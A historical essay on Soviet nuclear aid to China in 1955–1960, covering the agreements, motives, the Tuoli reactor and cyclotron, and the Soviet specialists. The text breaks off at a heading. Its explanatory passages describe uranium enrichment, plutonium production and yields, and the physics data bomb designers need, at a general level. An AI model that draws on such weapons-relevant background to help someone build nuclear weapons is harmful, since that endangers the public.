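# Soviet nuclear assistance to China in the 1950s and its withdrawal

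## What does it take to make an atomic bomb, and what did China have in 1954?

From 1955 to 1960, the Soviet Union gave China nuclear equipment, training and expert advice. The aid began with a reactor and a cyclotron for peaceful research, and expanded to uranium enrichment and the bomb itself after an agreement in October 1957. In June 1959 Moscow withheld the model atomic bomb it had promised, and by August 1960 it had withdrawn the last of its nuclear specialists. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), from the second half of 1959 the Chinese ministry in charge of the nuclear industry relied on the country's own capabilities to finish the bomb. China tested one on 16 October 1964. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, judge that the end of Soviet aid was a significant setback but came far too late to halt China's nuclear programme.

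### From ore to bomb

An atomic bomb draws its energy from a chain reaction in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei. Few materials, known as fissile materials, can sustain this reaction fast enough for a bomb. Bomb builders have relied on two of them, plutonium and uranium rich in the isotope U-235. (Isotopes are versions of one element that differ in weight but hardly at all in their chemistry.) Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, and natural uranium contains too little U-235, so a country that wants a bomb has to manufacture its fissile material.

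The work starts with mining uranium ore. Mills crush the ore and leach out the uranium, and chemical plants purify it. Of every thousand atoms in the purified metal, about seven are U-235, and nearly all the others are the slightly heavier U-238. For weapons, the share of U-235 has to rise from 0.7 percent to about 90 percent, through a process called enrichment.

Chemical methods are of little use for separating the two isotopes, because they react in almost the same way. An enrichment plant has to separate them by weight, which is easiest in a gas, so chemists first convert the uranium to uranium hexafluoride, a compound with fluorine that turns to gas when warmed. The compound corrodes many metals and reacts with moisture in the air, so every pump, pipe and seal in the plant has to withstand it without leaking.

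In gaseous diffusion, the method China would later use at its Lanzhou plant, compressors push this gas against a porous membrane. Lighter molecules move faster than heavier ones at the same temperature, so they pass through the pores slightly more often. A molecule of the gas weighs 349 atomic mass units if it contains U-235 and 352 if it contains U-238. Because speed varies with the inverse square root of weight, the lighter molecule travels only about 0.4 percent faster, and one pass through a membrane barely changes the mixture. The plant therefore repeats the step thousands of times, sending the slightly enriched gas forward and the slightly depleted gas back. Running the compressors takes enormous amounts of electricity.

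Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, which count how much sorting a plant has done. Most of the sorting needed to go from 0.7 to 90 percent U-235 takes place at the lower concentrations. Of the thousand atoms in the earlier example, a plant must remove 800 of the unwanted ones to reach 3.5 percent, roughly the level of power-station fuel, assuming for simplicity that it loses no U-235. To go from there to 90 percent, it must remove only about 192 more. A plant that can make reactor fuel in quantity has therefore already done most of the work needed for weapons material.

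A country can avoid enriching uranium by making plutonium instead. Inside a reactor, some of the U-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium over several days. A production reactor, a large reactor built to make plutonium, can run on natural uranium if it uses graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium. This step, called reprocessing, is difficult because used fuel is so radioactive that operators must handle it by remote control behind thick shielding.

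A programme that has fissile material, or expects to have it, must still build a weapon. Theorists calculate how the material will behave when conventional explosives force it into a state where the chain reaction can run away. Other teams make and fire the explosives, shape the uranium or plutonium, build the electronics and prepare a test site with instruments to record the result. Shen and Xia name isotope separation, reprocessing and detonation as the special techniques that distinguish a peaceful nuclear programme from a military one, and they estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union each took five to seven years to move from one to the other.

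Producing the fissile material is usually the slowest part of making a bomb. Designers can do calculations and experiment with ordinary explosives while the factories are being built, but nobody can detonate a bomb until a very large plant has run well for long enough to make the material for it. The dates in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018) fit this pattern. China carried out a dry run of its device, complete except for the uranium, on 20 November 1963. The Lanzhou plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964, and China tested the bomb nine months later.

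Soviet aid began with a research reactor and a cyclotron, which belong to a much earlier stage than all this. A research reactor is a small reactor used as a source of neutrons. Physicists use it to study how materials respond to neutrons, engineers learn on it how to control a chain reaction, and chemists get radioactive isotopes and small samples of plutonium to practise on. A cyclotron uses a magnet and a rapidly alternating electric field to accelerate charged particles in a widening spiral until they are fast enough to cause nuclear reactions in a target. It provides measurements and gives experimenters experience, but it doesn't produce a useful quantity of bomb material.

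Soviet officials understood the limits of such equipment. *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (Ichikawa 2019) examines a letter of 29 April 1954 in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister responsible for it, proposed giving China a reactor and accelerators. They estimated that even the most powerful of these machines would make no more than five grams of plutonium a day. A reactor running at that rate every day would produce less than two kilograms a year, and China had no plant to extract the plutonium from the used fuel. Kurchatov and Malyshev called the proposal only a first step, though they thought it would put China ahead of France in experimental equipment.

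### China's starting point

China had very little of this chain in 1954. Shen and Xia describe a weak industrial foundation, a low level of technology and a Western economic embargo, which kept China from buying what its factories could not make. They conclude that China could not have matched the American and Soviet pace without Soviet help, which leaves open whether it could have built a bomb alone with more time.

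China was as short of nuclear physicists as it was of equipment. In May 1957, Soviet specialists found only about 60 of them at the Institute of Physics in Beijing, which received the Soviet reactor and cyclotron and later became the Institute of Atomic Energy. The number in 1954 is unlikely to have been larger, since recruitment began between then and 1957.

Premier Zhou Enlai openly acknowledged China's shortage of specialists. In his *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting* (1955), delivered on 31 January to the State Council, China's cabinet, he admitted that after several briefings from scientists, he and his colleagues could recognise only the terms in the documents. In front of the meeting, he asked the minister Yang Xiufeng whether he understood atomic energy. Yang said no, and Zhou told him to attend the lectures. Zhou estimated that China would need at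 least 300 to 500 specialists to make use of the Soviet offer of help, and he accepted that students who entered university that year would not be able to contribute for four or five years.

Some of the experts China did have were doing other jobs. Qian Sanqiang, who directed the Institute of Physics, was also secretary general of the Academy of Sciences and vice-chairman of the national youth federation. Other leading physicists were running the teaching at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Long efforts to move another physicist from Zhejiang University to Beijing had failed, and Zhou proposed ordering him to go. Zhou also wanted the drilling crews of three ministries, some 80,000 people, taught to recognise uranium-bearing rock.

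The few scientists at the top were good, however. Qian had spent more than a decade in France and worked under Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie, who were among Europe's leading nuclear scientists. He came home in 1948, and the new communist government gave him money to buy nuclear instruments in Europe, according to the museum's biography, *Qian Sanqiang*. In 1951 Irène Joliot-Curie gave the radiochemist Yang Chengzong radium to support Chinese nuclear research.

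Peng Huanwu, a theorist, had studied in Britain under Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. Wang Ganchang went to Berlin to work with Hans Geiger and took his doctorate there under Lise Meitner, later one of the discoverers of fission. He was back in China by 1934, according to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research's *Remembering Founders*. The United States had trained far more Chinese scientists than any of these countries. About 5,000 Chinese students and scientists were there after the communist victory of 1949, and hundreds of them returned to China, according to the historian Zuoyue Wang's *Transnational Science during the Cold War* (2010).

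In their letter from Moscow, Kurchatov and Malyshev likewise rated Chinese nuclear physics low overall but picked out several physicists of high quality, among them a Peng who had studied with Born and a Wang who was probably Wang Ganchang. So China had people able to lead laboratories and judge foreign advisers' advice, but it lacked the hundreds of trained staff to work under them and the industry to build what they designed.

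### The alliance, the American threats and the decision of January 1955

The Soviet Union, China's only possible supplier, was also its ally. The two governments signed a thirty-year treaty on 14 February 1950, four months after the founding of the People's Republic. Article 1 of the *Treaty of Friendship, Alliance and Mutual Assistance* (1950), as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, required each party to give the other military and other assistance "with all the means at its disposal" if Japan or a state allied with Japan attacked it. The treaty also committed both sides to economic cooperation but did not mention nuclear weapons.

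Shen and Xia nevertheless read the phrase about "all the means" as a deliberate allusion to nuclear weapons. During Mao Zedong's stay in Moscow that winter, Stalin had shown him a film of the first Soviet atomic test and indicated that the Soviet Union could extend a "nuclear umbrella" over its allies, promising to defend them with its own nuclear weapons. The historian Victor Gobarev had earlier credited the wording to Zhou and described Soviet reluctance to accept it. Shen and Xia reply that the words were already in a Soviet draft of 9 January, before Zhou left Beijing.

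Stalin was willing to protect his allies but refused to share the secrets that would let them build their own bombs. When Mao's deputy Liu Shaoqi asked to tour Soviet nuclear installations in the summer of 1949, Stalin turned him down, according to the memoirs of Stalin's representative to the Chinese party. In Shen and Xia's account, the film strengthened Mao's resolve to have an independent Chinese bomb and not to depend on a Soviet promise. Mao had called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, but in the same period the head of the party's secret service was recruiting overseas Chinese scientists who knew about rockets and nuclear energy.

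China faced the threat of an American atomic attack during the Korean War. According to Kulacki's *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* (2020), President Truman sent the non-nuclear components of ten atomic weapons to Guam early in the war. At a press conference shortly after Chinese troops entered the war, he threatened to use such weapons. The Chinese general Lin Biao had argued against intervening partly because American bombs might fall on Chinese cities, and he refused to command the Chinese force. Officers had to calm soldiers who were afraid of the bomb. In April 1952 the Chinese army suspected that the Americans were firing "atomic shells", and the Academy of Sciences sent Wang Ganchang to the front to investigate (Zuoyue Wang, *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*, 2010). President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, again prepared to use atomic bombs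 if China would not accept his terms for an armistice.

A second confrontation began on 3 September 1954, when Chinese artillery shelled Jinmen, a small island off the mainland coast that the rival Nationalist government on Taiwan still held. The United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan that December. The Office of the Historian's *The Taiwan Straits Crises* lists nuclear weapons among the options the Eisenhower administration considered.

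The dates only partly support the common view, shared by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that Mao decided to build the bomb largely in response to these threats. The most explicit public threats of the Taiwan crisis came from Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and Vice-President Richard Nixon in March 1955, two months after Mao had decided. Mao had also asked the new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons as early as October 1954, and Khrushchev had offered him a small research reactor instead. Korea therefore explains more of the decision than the Taiwan Strait does. Status probably played a part too. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* points to the Western refusal to seat the People's Republic at the United Nations, and to Mao's assumption that the bomb would raise China's standing.

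The timing of China's decision to build a bomb depended partly on recent uranium finds in Liaoning in the north-east and Guangxi in the south. On 15 January 1955 Mao called an enlarged meeting of the party's Central Committee Secretariat to discuss them. The minister of geology, Li Siguang, his deputy Liu Jie, and Qian Sanqiang gave reports. Mao told them that the leadership had been occupied with other business until then, and that with Soviet assistance China must now succeed. He thought China could also succeed alone: "As long as we have people and resources, we can create miracles!" The meeting approved a nuclear weapons programme under the code name 02. Sixteen days later Zhou spoke to the State Council mainly about peaceful uses of atomic energy, but he also said that China had to understand its military uses.

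Mao argued that to get the bomb, China had to spend less on its army and more on industry. In his *Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting* (1956), he told the Politburo on 25 April that a country that did not want to be bullied could not do without the bomb. Military and administrative costs were taking 30 percent of the state budget under the first five-year plan. Mao wanted to cut them to about 20 percent under the second and spend the difference on factories and machines. Anyone who wanted the bomb badly enough, he said, would agree to the cut.

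## Why did the Soviet Union agree to help?

Moscow made two separate decisions. In January 1955 it offered China equipment for peaceful nuclear research, and in the summer of 1957 it agreed to help with the bomb. Soviet nuclear officials had drawn up plans for the research equipment months before Mao asked for help. Moscow agreed to help with the bomb only after almost three years of Chinese requests and a crisis in its own leadership.

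### From a research reactor to the bomb

Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, while he was still competing with other Soviet leaders to succeed Stalin. Mao told him that China was interested in atomic energy and nuclear weapons and hoped for Soviet help. Shen and Xia, who rely here largely on memoirs, write that the request surprised Khrushchev. He argued that China should spend its scarce capital on its economy, since Soviet nuclear weapons already protected it. He then offered a very small reactor for training staff and studying atomic physics, but no help with weapons. Gobarev called this a refusal, while Shen and Xia call it a compromise.

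The Soviet Union had good reasons to hold back. It wanted to remain the only nuclear power in the socialist bloc, and it was discussing arms control with the West. On 30 September 1954 it softened its position at the United Nations, accepting that half of the agreed cuts in conventional forces could come before any ban on nuclear weapons.

On 23 October Mao discussed the bomb with the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. Shen and Xia quote his remark that China had just started scientific research. But the Digital Archive's *Minutes of Talks with Mao Tse-tung, Beijing, 23 October 1954. Extracts* (1954) shows that he went on to say China had no money and "cannot possibly undertake it now". Mao may have been hiding his plans from a foreign leader. But when he launched the weapons programme less than three months later, he gave Soviet assistance as a reason it must succeed.

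Moscow announced that assistance on 17 January 1955, promising reactors, accelerator designs and nuclear materials to China and several Eastern European countries. According to Shen and Xia, the announcement apparently resulted from Mao's secret meeting two days earlier. That seems unlikely, because Soviet officials had recommended a very similar package the previous December, and Zhou Enlai told the State Council on 31 January that the leadership had already discussed the matter many times.

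China soon asked for more. Ivan Arkhipov, who headed the Soviet specialists in China, wrote in his memoirs that Chinese officials said repeatedly during the reactor's construction that they mainly wanted to learn how to extract material for a bomb. The Soviet side did not respond. In August 1956 the chairman of China's planning commission, Li Fuchun, asked for comprehensive help with missiles. Moscow offered lecturers, teaching materials and places for 50 students. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the missile programme, was "very disappointed". A Chinese report that October estimated that on these terms the country would need at least seven or eight years before it could research and produce missiles.

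According to Shen and Xia, Moscow faced a dilemma in these months. It was proposing a disarmament treaty that would bind China, so it needed Chinese support, and nuclear aid was the obvious way to get it. But a Chinese weapons programme would complicate the treaty negotiations.

The Soviet position began to shift in the spring. On 30 March 1957 Moscow signed an accord on missile training and promised two R-1 missiles, based on the German V-2. In June, Nie asked Arkhipov for help with both atomic bombs and missiles, and Arkhipov said he would have to wait for instructions. That same month Khrushchev defeated an attempt to remove him, and the party's Central Committee expelled his opponents Georgii Malenkov, Lazar Kaganovich and Vyacheslav Molotov. On 5 July Khrushchev sent Anastas Mikoyan to China to seek Mao's view, and Mao backed Khrushchev. Arkhipov told Nie on 22 July that the Soviet government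 was willing to help. A Chinese delegation of more than 40 people then went to Moscow, and on 15 October the two governments signed the agreement on new defence technology, the 1957 accord.

### The six agreements

Shen and Xia count six agreements between the two countries on nuclear science, industry and weapons.

| Date | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 1955 | Uranium | Joint prospecting. China organises the mining with Soviet technology and equipment, meets its own needs first and sells the surplus to the Soviet Union. |
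| 27 April 1955 | Nuclear physics | A research reactor, a cyclotron, fuel and training. |
| July–August 1956 | Uranium (revision) | China manages prospecting and mining alone. The Soviet Union withdraws its investment but leaves its experts in place and goes on selling equipment. |
| 17 August 1956 | Nuclear industry | Soviet help in building nuclear facilities and laboratories. |
| 15 October 1957 | Weapons (the 1957 accord) | Help with a complete nuclear industry, the bomb and missiles. |
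| 29 September 1958 | Nuclear industry (additional agreement) | Detailed terms for individual projects, due for completion in 1959 or 1960. |

The list omits the missile accord of March 1957 and the agreement of 26 March 1956 by which eleven socialist countries founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. China took on 20 percent of the institute's costs and the Soviet Union 50 percent.

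Two dates in the literature are doubtful. Shen and Xia date the first uranium agreement to 20 January 1955 in their narrative but to 1954 in their final tally. The 1955 date is almost certainly right, because Chinese officials wrote of "the 20 January 1955 agreement" when they accepted its revision. The historian Austin Jersild quotes them in the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*. Jersild dates the revision to January 1955, but the documents he cites for it are from July and August 1956.

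The other doubtful date is 15 May 1957. Ichikawa, following the Russian historian B. T. Kulik, reports that the Soviet government signed a secret agreement that day to give China a model of an atomic bomb and technical documents. That would make it hard to explain why Nie was still asking for help with the bomb in June, or why Arkhipov had no instructions. The promise also matches the one in the accord of 15 October, so someone may have recorded the wrong month.

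### Matching American aid

The argument that the Soviet nuclear industry had its own reasons to help China rests on two letters signed by Igor Kurchatov. He and the minister Vyacheslav Malyshev sent one of them to Malenkov, then premier, on 29 April 1954, five months before Khrushchev's visit. They argued that the United States was developing nuclear research in Western Europe to use European scientists' results for military purposes, and that the Soviet Union should join forces with scientists in its own bloc. Their proposal for China included seven tons of heavy water for 24 million rubles, more than the price of a cyclotron and a second accelerator combined.

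On 28 December 1954 Kurchatov and Malyshev wrote again, this time to the Central Committee. Malyshev's deputy, Boris Vannikov, also signed. They now wanted to equip Poland and Czechoslovakia as well as China, and pointed to American support for Belgium, West Germany, Switzerland, Norway and Japan. They estimated that an experimental reactor, including fuel, equipment and construction, would cost about 18.5 million rubles.

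Ichikawa thinks scientific curiosity also motivated the letters. The Cold War had cut Soviet scientists off from the West, whereas some of their Chinese colleagues had worked in Western laboratories only a few years earlier. In Ichikawa's view, Soviet scientists often wanted to exchange knowledge more than to teach.

The letters explain the civil aid of 1955 well. They account for its timing and for why Moscow offered the same kind of help to Eastern Europe, which Khrushchev's need for Mao's support cannot explain. Moscow concluded a series of such agreements with its European allies and China in April and May 1955. The earlier proposal also went to Malenkov, one of Khrushchev's chief rivals, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation centred on Khrushchev. Still, China received a reactor of 6,500 to 10,000 kilowatts, although neither letter had suggested more than 5,000. The engineers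 may have revised their plans, or Khrushchev may have wanted to please Mao.

The letters are much weaker evidence of why the Soviet Union agreed to weapons aid in 1957. Ichikawa treats the later promise of a model bomb as a sign that the leadership had adopted the proposals, at least to some extent. But Kurchatov and his co-signatories recommended research reactors, accelerators, small amounts of nuclear material and training, and in the passages Ichikawa quotes they do not propose giving an ally a bomb.

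### Did Moscow need Chinese uranium?

In the December letter, Kurchatov and his colleagues mentioned the uranium resources of China, Poland and Czechoslovakia as a reason for equipping those countries. In their 1988 history *China Builds the Bomb*, John Lewis and Xue Litai made the much stronger claim that further progress in the Soviet nuclear programme depended on Chinese ore, and that Moscow had unofficially pledged full-scale assistance in the winter of 1955–56 to get it.

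Shen and Xia, citing Chinese foreign ministry documents, reject the view that the Soviet Union helped because it needed Chinese uranium. On 9 July 1956 the Soviet Union itself proposed revising the uranium agreement so that China would run its own prospecting and mining, and offered to withdraw Soviet investment. It would hardly have offered to give up its share in the mines if its weapons programme had depended on them.

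Jersild, using the same archive file, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his account for the Wilson Center, the original agreement kept the uranium in China "for the internal needs of the country", and China willingly gave up this protection and began exporting ore to the Soviet Union. The two accounts conflict over the original terms, since in Shen and Xia's version Moscow could already buy the surplus. They are easier to reconcile on the revision, because Moscow could stop investing in Chinese mines and still buy their ore. Shen and Xia's rebuttal therefore counts against the claim that the Soviet programme depended on Chinese mines, but it doesn't rule out Soviet interest in the ore.

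Chinese uranium may well have made the civil programme more attractive to Moscow in 1955, but the Soviet Union needed it less by the time it agreed to help with the bomb. From the end of 1949 Soviet officials had pressed their Eastern European allies hard for uranium. According to Ichikawa, that pressure eased after prospectors found rich deposits in Kazakhstan and other parts of Central Asia from 1956 onwards.

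### Khrushchev's debt to Mao

Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev gave nuclear aid when he was politically weak and wanted Mao's backing. In 1954 he was fighting for the leadership, and in 1957 he had only just survived an attempt to remove him. Roderick MacFarquhar made the same argument about 1957 in the early 1980s, before either country opened its archives.

The best evidence for this view is the timing of events that summer. Arkhipov had no answer for Nie in June, Mao gave his support in early July, and Arkhipov had an answer by 22 July. But the link between Mao's support and Arkhipov's answer is an inference. Shen and Xia "strongly believe" Khrushchev personally made the decision to repay Mao, but they quote no document in which he gave that reason.

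*The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024) states that Khrushchev decided in the spring of 1957 to give China the technology for a bomb and have Soviet scientists teach Chinese specialists to make one. If so, the June crisis cannot have caused the decision. But the paper's only source for this date is an article published four decades later by Evgeny Negin, a Soviet bomb designer, and Yuri Smirnov. The date also fits poorly with Arkhipov's reply to Nie. Soviet nuclear scientists did reach Beijing in May, but their first task was to train Chinese colleagues to study enriched uranium and plutonium and to supervise experiments on the reactor, which they could have done under the civil agreements.

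Khrushchev may have decided to help in the spring of 1957 without telling anyone in Beijing. Even if he had not, the June crisis, when his colleagues tried to remove him, does not easily explain the missile accord reached that March. Shen and Xia attribute the accord largely to the help China gave Moscow during the upheavals in Poland and Hungary in October 1956. Khrushchev therefore already owed Mao a favor before the crisis, which probably made him return it sooner and on more generous terms.

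Gobarev put more weight on conviction. He portrayed Khrushchev as the last romantic believer in world socialist revolution, who saw China as the Soviet Union's most important ally. Khrushchev took a somewhat similar tone in recollections quoted by Pantsov and Pivovarov, where he described building up defences together as an obvious step "in our common interests". But he was looking back after the alliance had collapsed, and had good reason to stress how generous he had been. A bigger problem for this explanation is that his beliefs do not seem to have changed between 1954 and 1957, while his answers to China did. In 1954 he offered Mao only a small reactor, and in 1956 the party he headed answered a request for comprehensive missile aid with little more than training.

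A recent Chinese study, *The Soviet Union's understanding and reaction to China's development of atomic bombs* (Cui and Wang, 2025), also suggests that Moscow agreed reluctantly. According to the study, Moscow had turned down earlier requests because it thought China lacked the economic and technical capacity to develop atomic weapons and could rely on Soviet protection. It expanded its help to include the bomb in 1957 without changing its view of the Chinese project.

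A more modest version of Gobarev's argument holds up. Shen and Xia themselves say the Soviet Union gave the aid partly because China's influence in the socialist bloc was growing and partly because it wanted to avoid a breach with China. Mao's approval was worth seeking because other communist parties paid attention to it. The alliance made nuclear aid conceivable, and Khrushchev's difficulties at home best explain why he granted so much of it in the summer of 1957.

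### What Moscow received in return

China paid for some of the help in ordinary ways. It agreed to reimburse all Soviet expenses under the missile accord of March 1957. Under the 1957 accord, the Soviet Union was to sell China the industrial equipment for enriching uranium. The uranium agreement of 1955 entitled the Soviet Union to buy surplus ore.

China also offered strategic favours. According to Jersild, China let the Soviet Union treat the Chinese north-east almost as its own territory, with transport and communication links across the border and access to military depots that could service Soviet aircraft. In the spring of 1956 Zhou responded warmly to a Soviet request for long-wave radio stations on the Chinese coast, a project that later caused a serious quarrel.

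China's political support was the most important reason. Besides backing Khrushchev against his rivals, China publicly endorsed Soviet disarmament proposals while secretly working on a bomb. Zhou's speech of 31 January 1955, which Shen and Xia reprint, included plans for a nationwide signature campaign. Villagers were to vote by show of hands at mass meetings to welcome Soviet help with peaceful atomic energy and to oppose the production and use of atomic weapons, although Mao had by then approved China's weapons programme.

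China continued to give the Soviet Union political support after the 1957 accord. On 10 December 1957 the Soviet Union proposed that the three nuclear powers suspend testing for two or three years, and within days the Chinese government declared its full support. The Wilson Center describes this support as China's side of an exchange for technical assistance, and the support ended when the Soviet Union stopped providing that assistance.

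### A peaceful purpose without inspections

Moscow presented its 1955 aid as entirely civilian. In its January statement it referred to the peaceful use of atomic energy, and the title of the agreement of 27 April 1955 included the phrase "the Needs of Chinese National Economic Development". A former head of the Institute of Physics told Shen in an interview that the papers Soviet specialists handed over before the 1957 accord never covered how to develop nuclear weapons.

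Mao, however, wanted the aid to help China build nuclear weapons. On 18 February 1955 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a formal plan for developing them, more than two months before China signed the reactor agreement. Zhou had already told the State Council that with Soviet help and serious effort "we will be able to master atomic weapons". Moscow knew that China wanted weapons but chose not to discuss it. If Arkhipov's memoirs are accurate, Chinese officials were fairly open about this aim with the Soviet side.

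There is no sign that Moscow used the agreements to enforce the civil purpose. In their summaries of the agreements, Shen and Xia mention no Chinese pledge to keep the equipment out of a weapons programme, no right of inspection and no duty to return equipment, fuel or plutonium if cooperation ended, though the summaries may omit such clauses. Apart from payment, the only obligation of this kind that they record is China's promise, in the missile accord of March 1957, to keep the assistance secret. International inspection was not yet an option in 1955, because the International Atomic Energy Agency, which now inspects civil nuclear plants, was not established until July 1957. In October of that year the two governments signed an agreement to build a bomb, so a peaceful-use pledge would no longer have made sense.

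Moscow had leverage over the programme mainly because it supplied the reactor's fuel, the industrial equipment and the specialists, and could stop sending them.

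## What did the reactor, the cyclotron and the training give China?

The reactor and cyclotron that China received under the agreement of 27 April 1955 were valuable mainly for making measurements and training people.

### The two machines at Tuoli

The reactor produced 7,000 kilowatts of heat, according to Chen (2025), in *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system*. It slowed neutrons with heavy water, in which a heavier isotope of hydrogen replaces the ordinary one. Heavy water absorbs very few neutrons, which leaves more for experiments. The cyclotron was 1.2 metres across and could accelerate particles to energies of 12.5 to 25 million electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.) This was a large step for the Institute of Physics. The accelerator that its own staff finished in 1955 reached only 0.7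 million electronvolts, according to Liu (2025), in *Disciplines transmutation prompted by “Two Bombs and One Satellite” project*.

The Soviet side designed both the reactor and the cyclotron. According to the official Chinese history quoted by Ichikawa, China's share of the work was to supply survey data and a sketch of the layout, help review the Soviet design and turn it into construction drawings. Soviet experts led by N. V. Solonov and A. G. Alekseev helped build the site at Tuoli, on the south-western outskirts of Beijing. The agreement also required Moscow to supply enough nuclear fuel to keep the reactor running.

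Construction began in May 1956. The reactor went critical on 13 June 1958, meaning that its chain reaction sustained itself. The cyclotron started up the same year. The two sides held a handover ceremony on 27 September, almost three and a half years after signing the agreement.

### How much plutonium could the reactor make?

In 1954 the Soviet planners proposed a reactor of up to 5,000 kilowatts, with a limit of five grams of plutonium a day. That is one gram per megawatt-day, the heat from 1,000 kilowatts running for a day. The figure is physically plausible. Splitting about one gram of U-235 releases one megawatt-day of heat, and each fission releases two or three neutrons. One of these must keep the chain reaction going, and at best about one other turns an atom of U-238 into plutonium.

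If the proposed reactor had run at full power every day, its yearly output would have been:

5 grams × 365 days = 1,825 grams, or about 1.8 kilograms

A simple plutonium bomb of the Nagasaki type contains about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so making enough for one bomb would have taken 3.3 years. China received a more powerful reactor, which at 7,000 kilowatts and the same rate could have made about 2.6 kilograms a year, enough for a bomb in about 2.3 years. Both output estimates are upper limits. Enriched fuel, which the planners considered for one version of the reactor, yields less plutonium because it contains less U-238.

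In theory, the Tuoli reactor could have made enough plutonium for one bomb before 1964. But it would have had to run continuously at full power, leaving little room for research. China would also have had to remove the Soviet-supplied fuel, ask Moscow for more, and extract the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, which it did not have. Its first pilot reprocessing plant began operating only in September 1968, according to *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service's translation of parts of the official history.

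Shen and Xia report that Chinese scientists obtained a small amount of plutonium from a heavy-water reactor with Soviet help. The institute's chemists later helped develop a solvent process for separating plutonium from uranium. China adopted this process in 1964 in place of an older method in the Soviet design.

### Experiments and material tests

To calculate a chain reaction, bomb designers need to know how likely a neutron of a given energy is to split a nucleus, bounce off it or be absorbed. Physicists express each probability as a cross-section, the size of the target the nucleus presents to the neutron. To measure one, they send neutrons through a thin sample and count how often each outcome occurs.

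A heavy-water reactor produces very large numbers of neutrons, but many are slow, whereas most of the fissions in a bomb are caused by fast neutrons. A cyclotron can produce fast neutrons by firing particles at a light element such as beryllium, so physicists could study a wider range of neutron energies with both machines than with either alone.

The Ninth Institute, which designed the bomb, used the Institute of Atomic Energy's equipment and some of its staff for its neutron experiments, according to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service translation. After Moscow withheld the model bomb, the institute's most urgent tasks, according to Chen, included measuring the properties of fast neutrons and developing a neutron source to start the chain reaction. Its physicists also measured cross-sections for fission, and for reactions between isotopes of hydrogen and lithium, which matter in a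 hydrogen bomb.

It is hard to tell how much of this work depended on the Soviet machines. Su and Tian (2021), in *Soviet Aid and the Construction of the Lanzhou Cyclotron*, write that the Tuoli cyclotron "played an important role" in developing the atomic bomb, but give no example. Chen does not match the measurements to particular machines, and the institute also had accelerators that its own staff had built. Since bomb designers mainly needed data on fast neutrons, the accelerators probably supplied more of it than the reactor.

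Reactors are also useful for testing materials. Neutrons knock atoms out of place in metals, and fuel can swell or crack as it burns, so engineers test new fuel in a working reactor before they make it in quantity. In September 1965 Chinese officials and engineers reviewed the fuel for the country's first plutonium-production reactor. They judged it good enough for large-scale production, partly on the basis of trials in an existing reactor. Tests of fuel for a nuclear submarine began in May 1966. The official history does not identify the reactor used in either case. It may have been the one from the Soviet Union, but by then the institute also had a second research reactor, which its staff had designed.

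Chemists at the institute also ran a pilot facility for uranium hexafluoride, the gas the Lanzhou plant needed. The cyclotron later had civilian uses. *New Application of Cyclotron in National Economical Development*, written for the machine's thirtieth anniversary, describes studies of radiation damage and of wear in materials, and trial production of isotopes for industry.

### The Soviet teachers

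From May 1957 to November 1959, Evgeny Vorobyev led a team of about a dozen Soviet specialists at the institute. They trained Chinese colleagues, supervised experiments and wrote teaching plans and course materials. Meng Gefei, a senior figure at the institute, credited Vorobyev with teaching the Chinese how to build reactors, organise research and overcome technical problems.

Shen and Xia see Vorobyev's posting as proof that Moscow sincerely wanted to help China's peaceful programme. His career suggests that peaceful and military help were already hard to separate when he arrived, five months before the 1957 accord. According to Ichikawa, he had been scientific head of an enterprise at Chelyabinsk-40, a Soviet centre for producing nuclear weapons material, since 1952. The official who sent him to Beijing ran the defence section of the Soviet party's Central Committee. Much of what his team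 taught about plutonium and enriched uranium would have been useful for either purpose. A different group of Soviet specialists gave the lectures on bomb design in the summer of 1958.

Su and Tian used Chinese archives to study how Soviet engineers worked with their Chinese colleagues on a second cyclotron, 1.5 metres across, at Lanzhou. The Soviet Union had promised help with it in August 1956. The Soviet side designed the machine and supplied its most important parts, at an estimated cost of 8.7 million rubles for equipment and materials. China was to provide about 3,500 components, but it repeatedly asked the Soviet side to take over the ones that needed the greatest precision. Nine Soviet engineers arrived between September 1959 and March 1960 to guide the installation. Su and Tian describe the relationship as one between expert and student.

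An inspection in May 1959 shows why drawings alone were not enough. Gusev, a Soviet engineer, noticed that a crack in the protective wall ran into a corridor, where it could expose technicians to radiation. He also warned that the base of the main magnets might sink and tilt the equipment. Many fittings shown in the Soviet drawings were missing from the laboratory hall, and others were in the wrong place. The Chinese builders had followed drawings from a Chinese design institute and did not know they had to report every change to the Soviet experts. Gusev demanded they stop work immediately.

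Chinese physicists finished the Lanzhou cyclotron in 1963, after the Soviet engineers had gone home. They used technical material the engineers had left behind and their own knowledge of physics. They had also seen a smaller Soviet machine completed in Beijing, and several of the Lanzhou team had come from the institutes there.

Soviet geologists did a similar job in uranium prospecting. They stayed after China took over the work in 1956, and the Soviet Union sent 43 geological experts in 1958, according to Ichikawa. Chinese prospectors had found uranium before the joint surveys began, so what the Soviets did was help them search more widely and equip the mines.

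### Students abroad and the institute at Dubna

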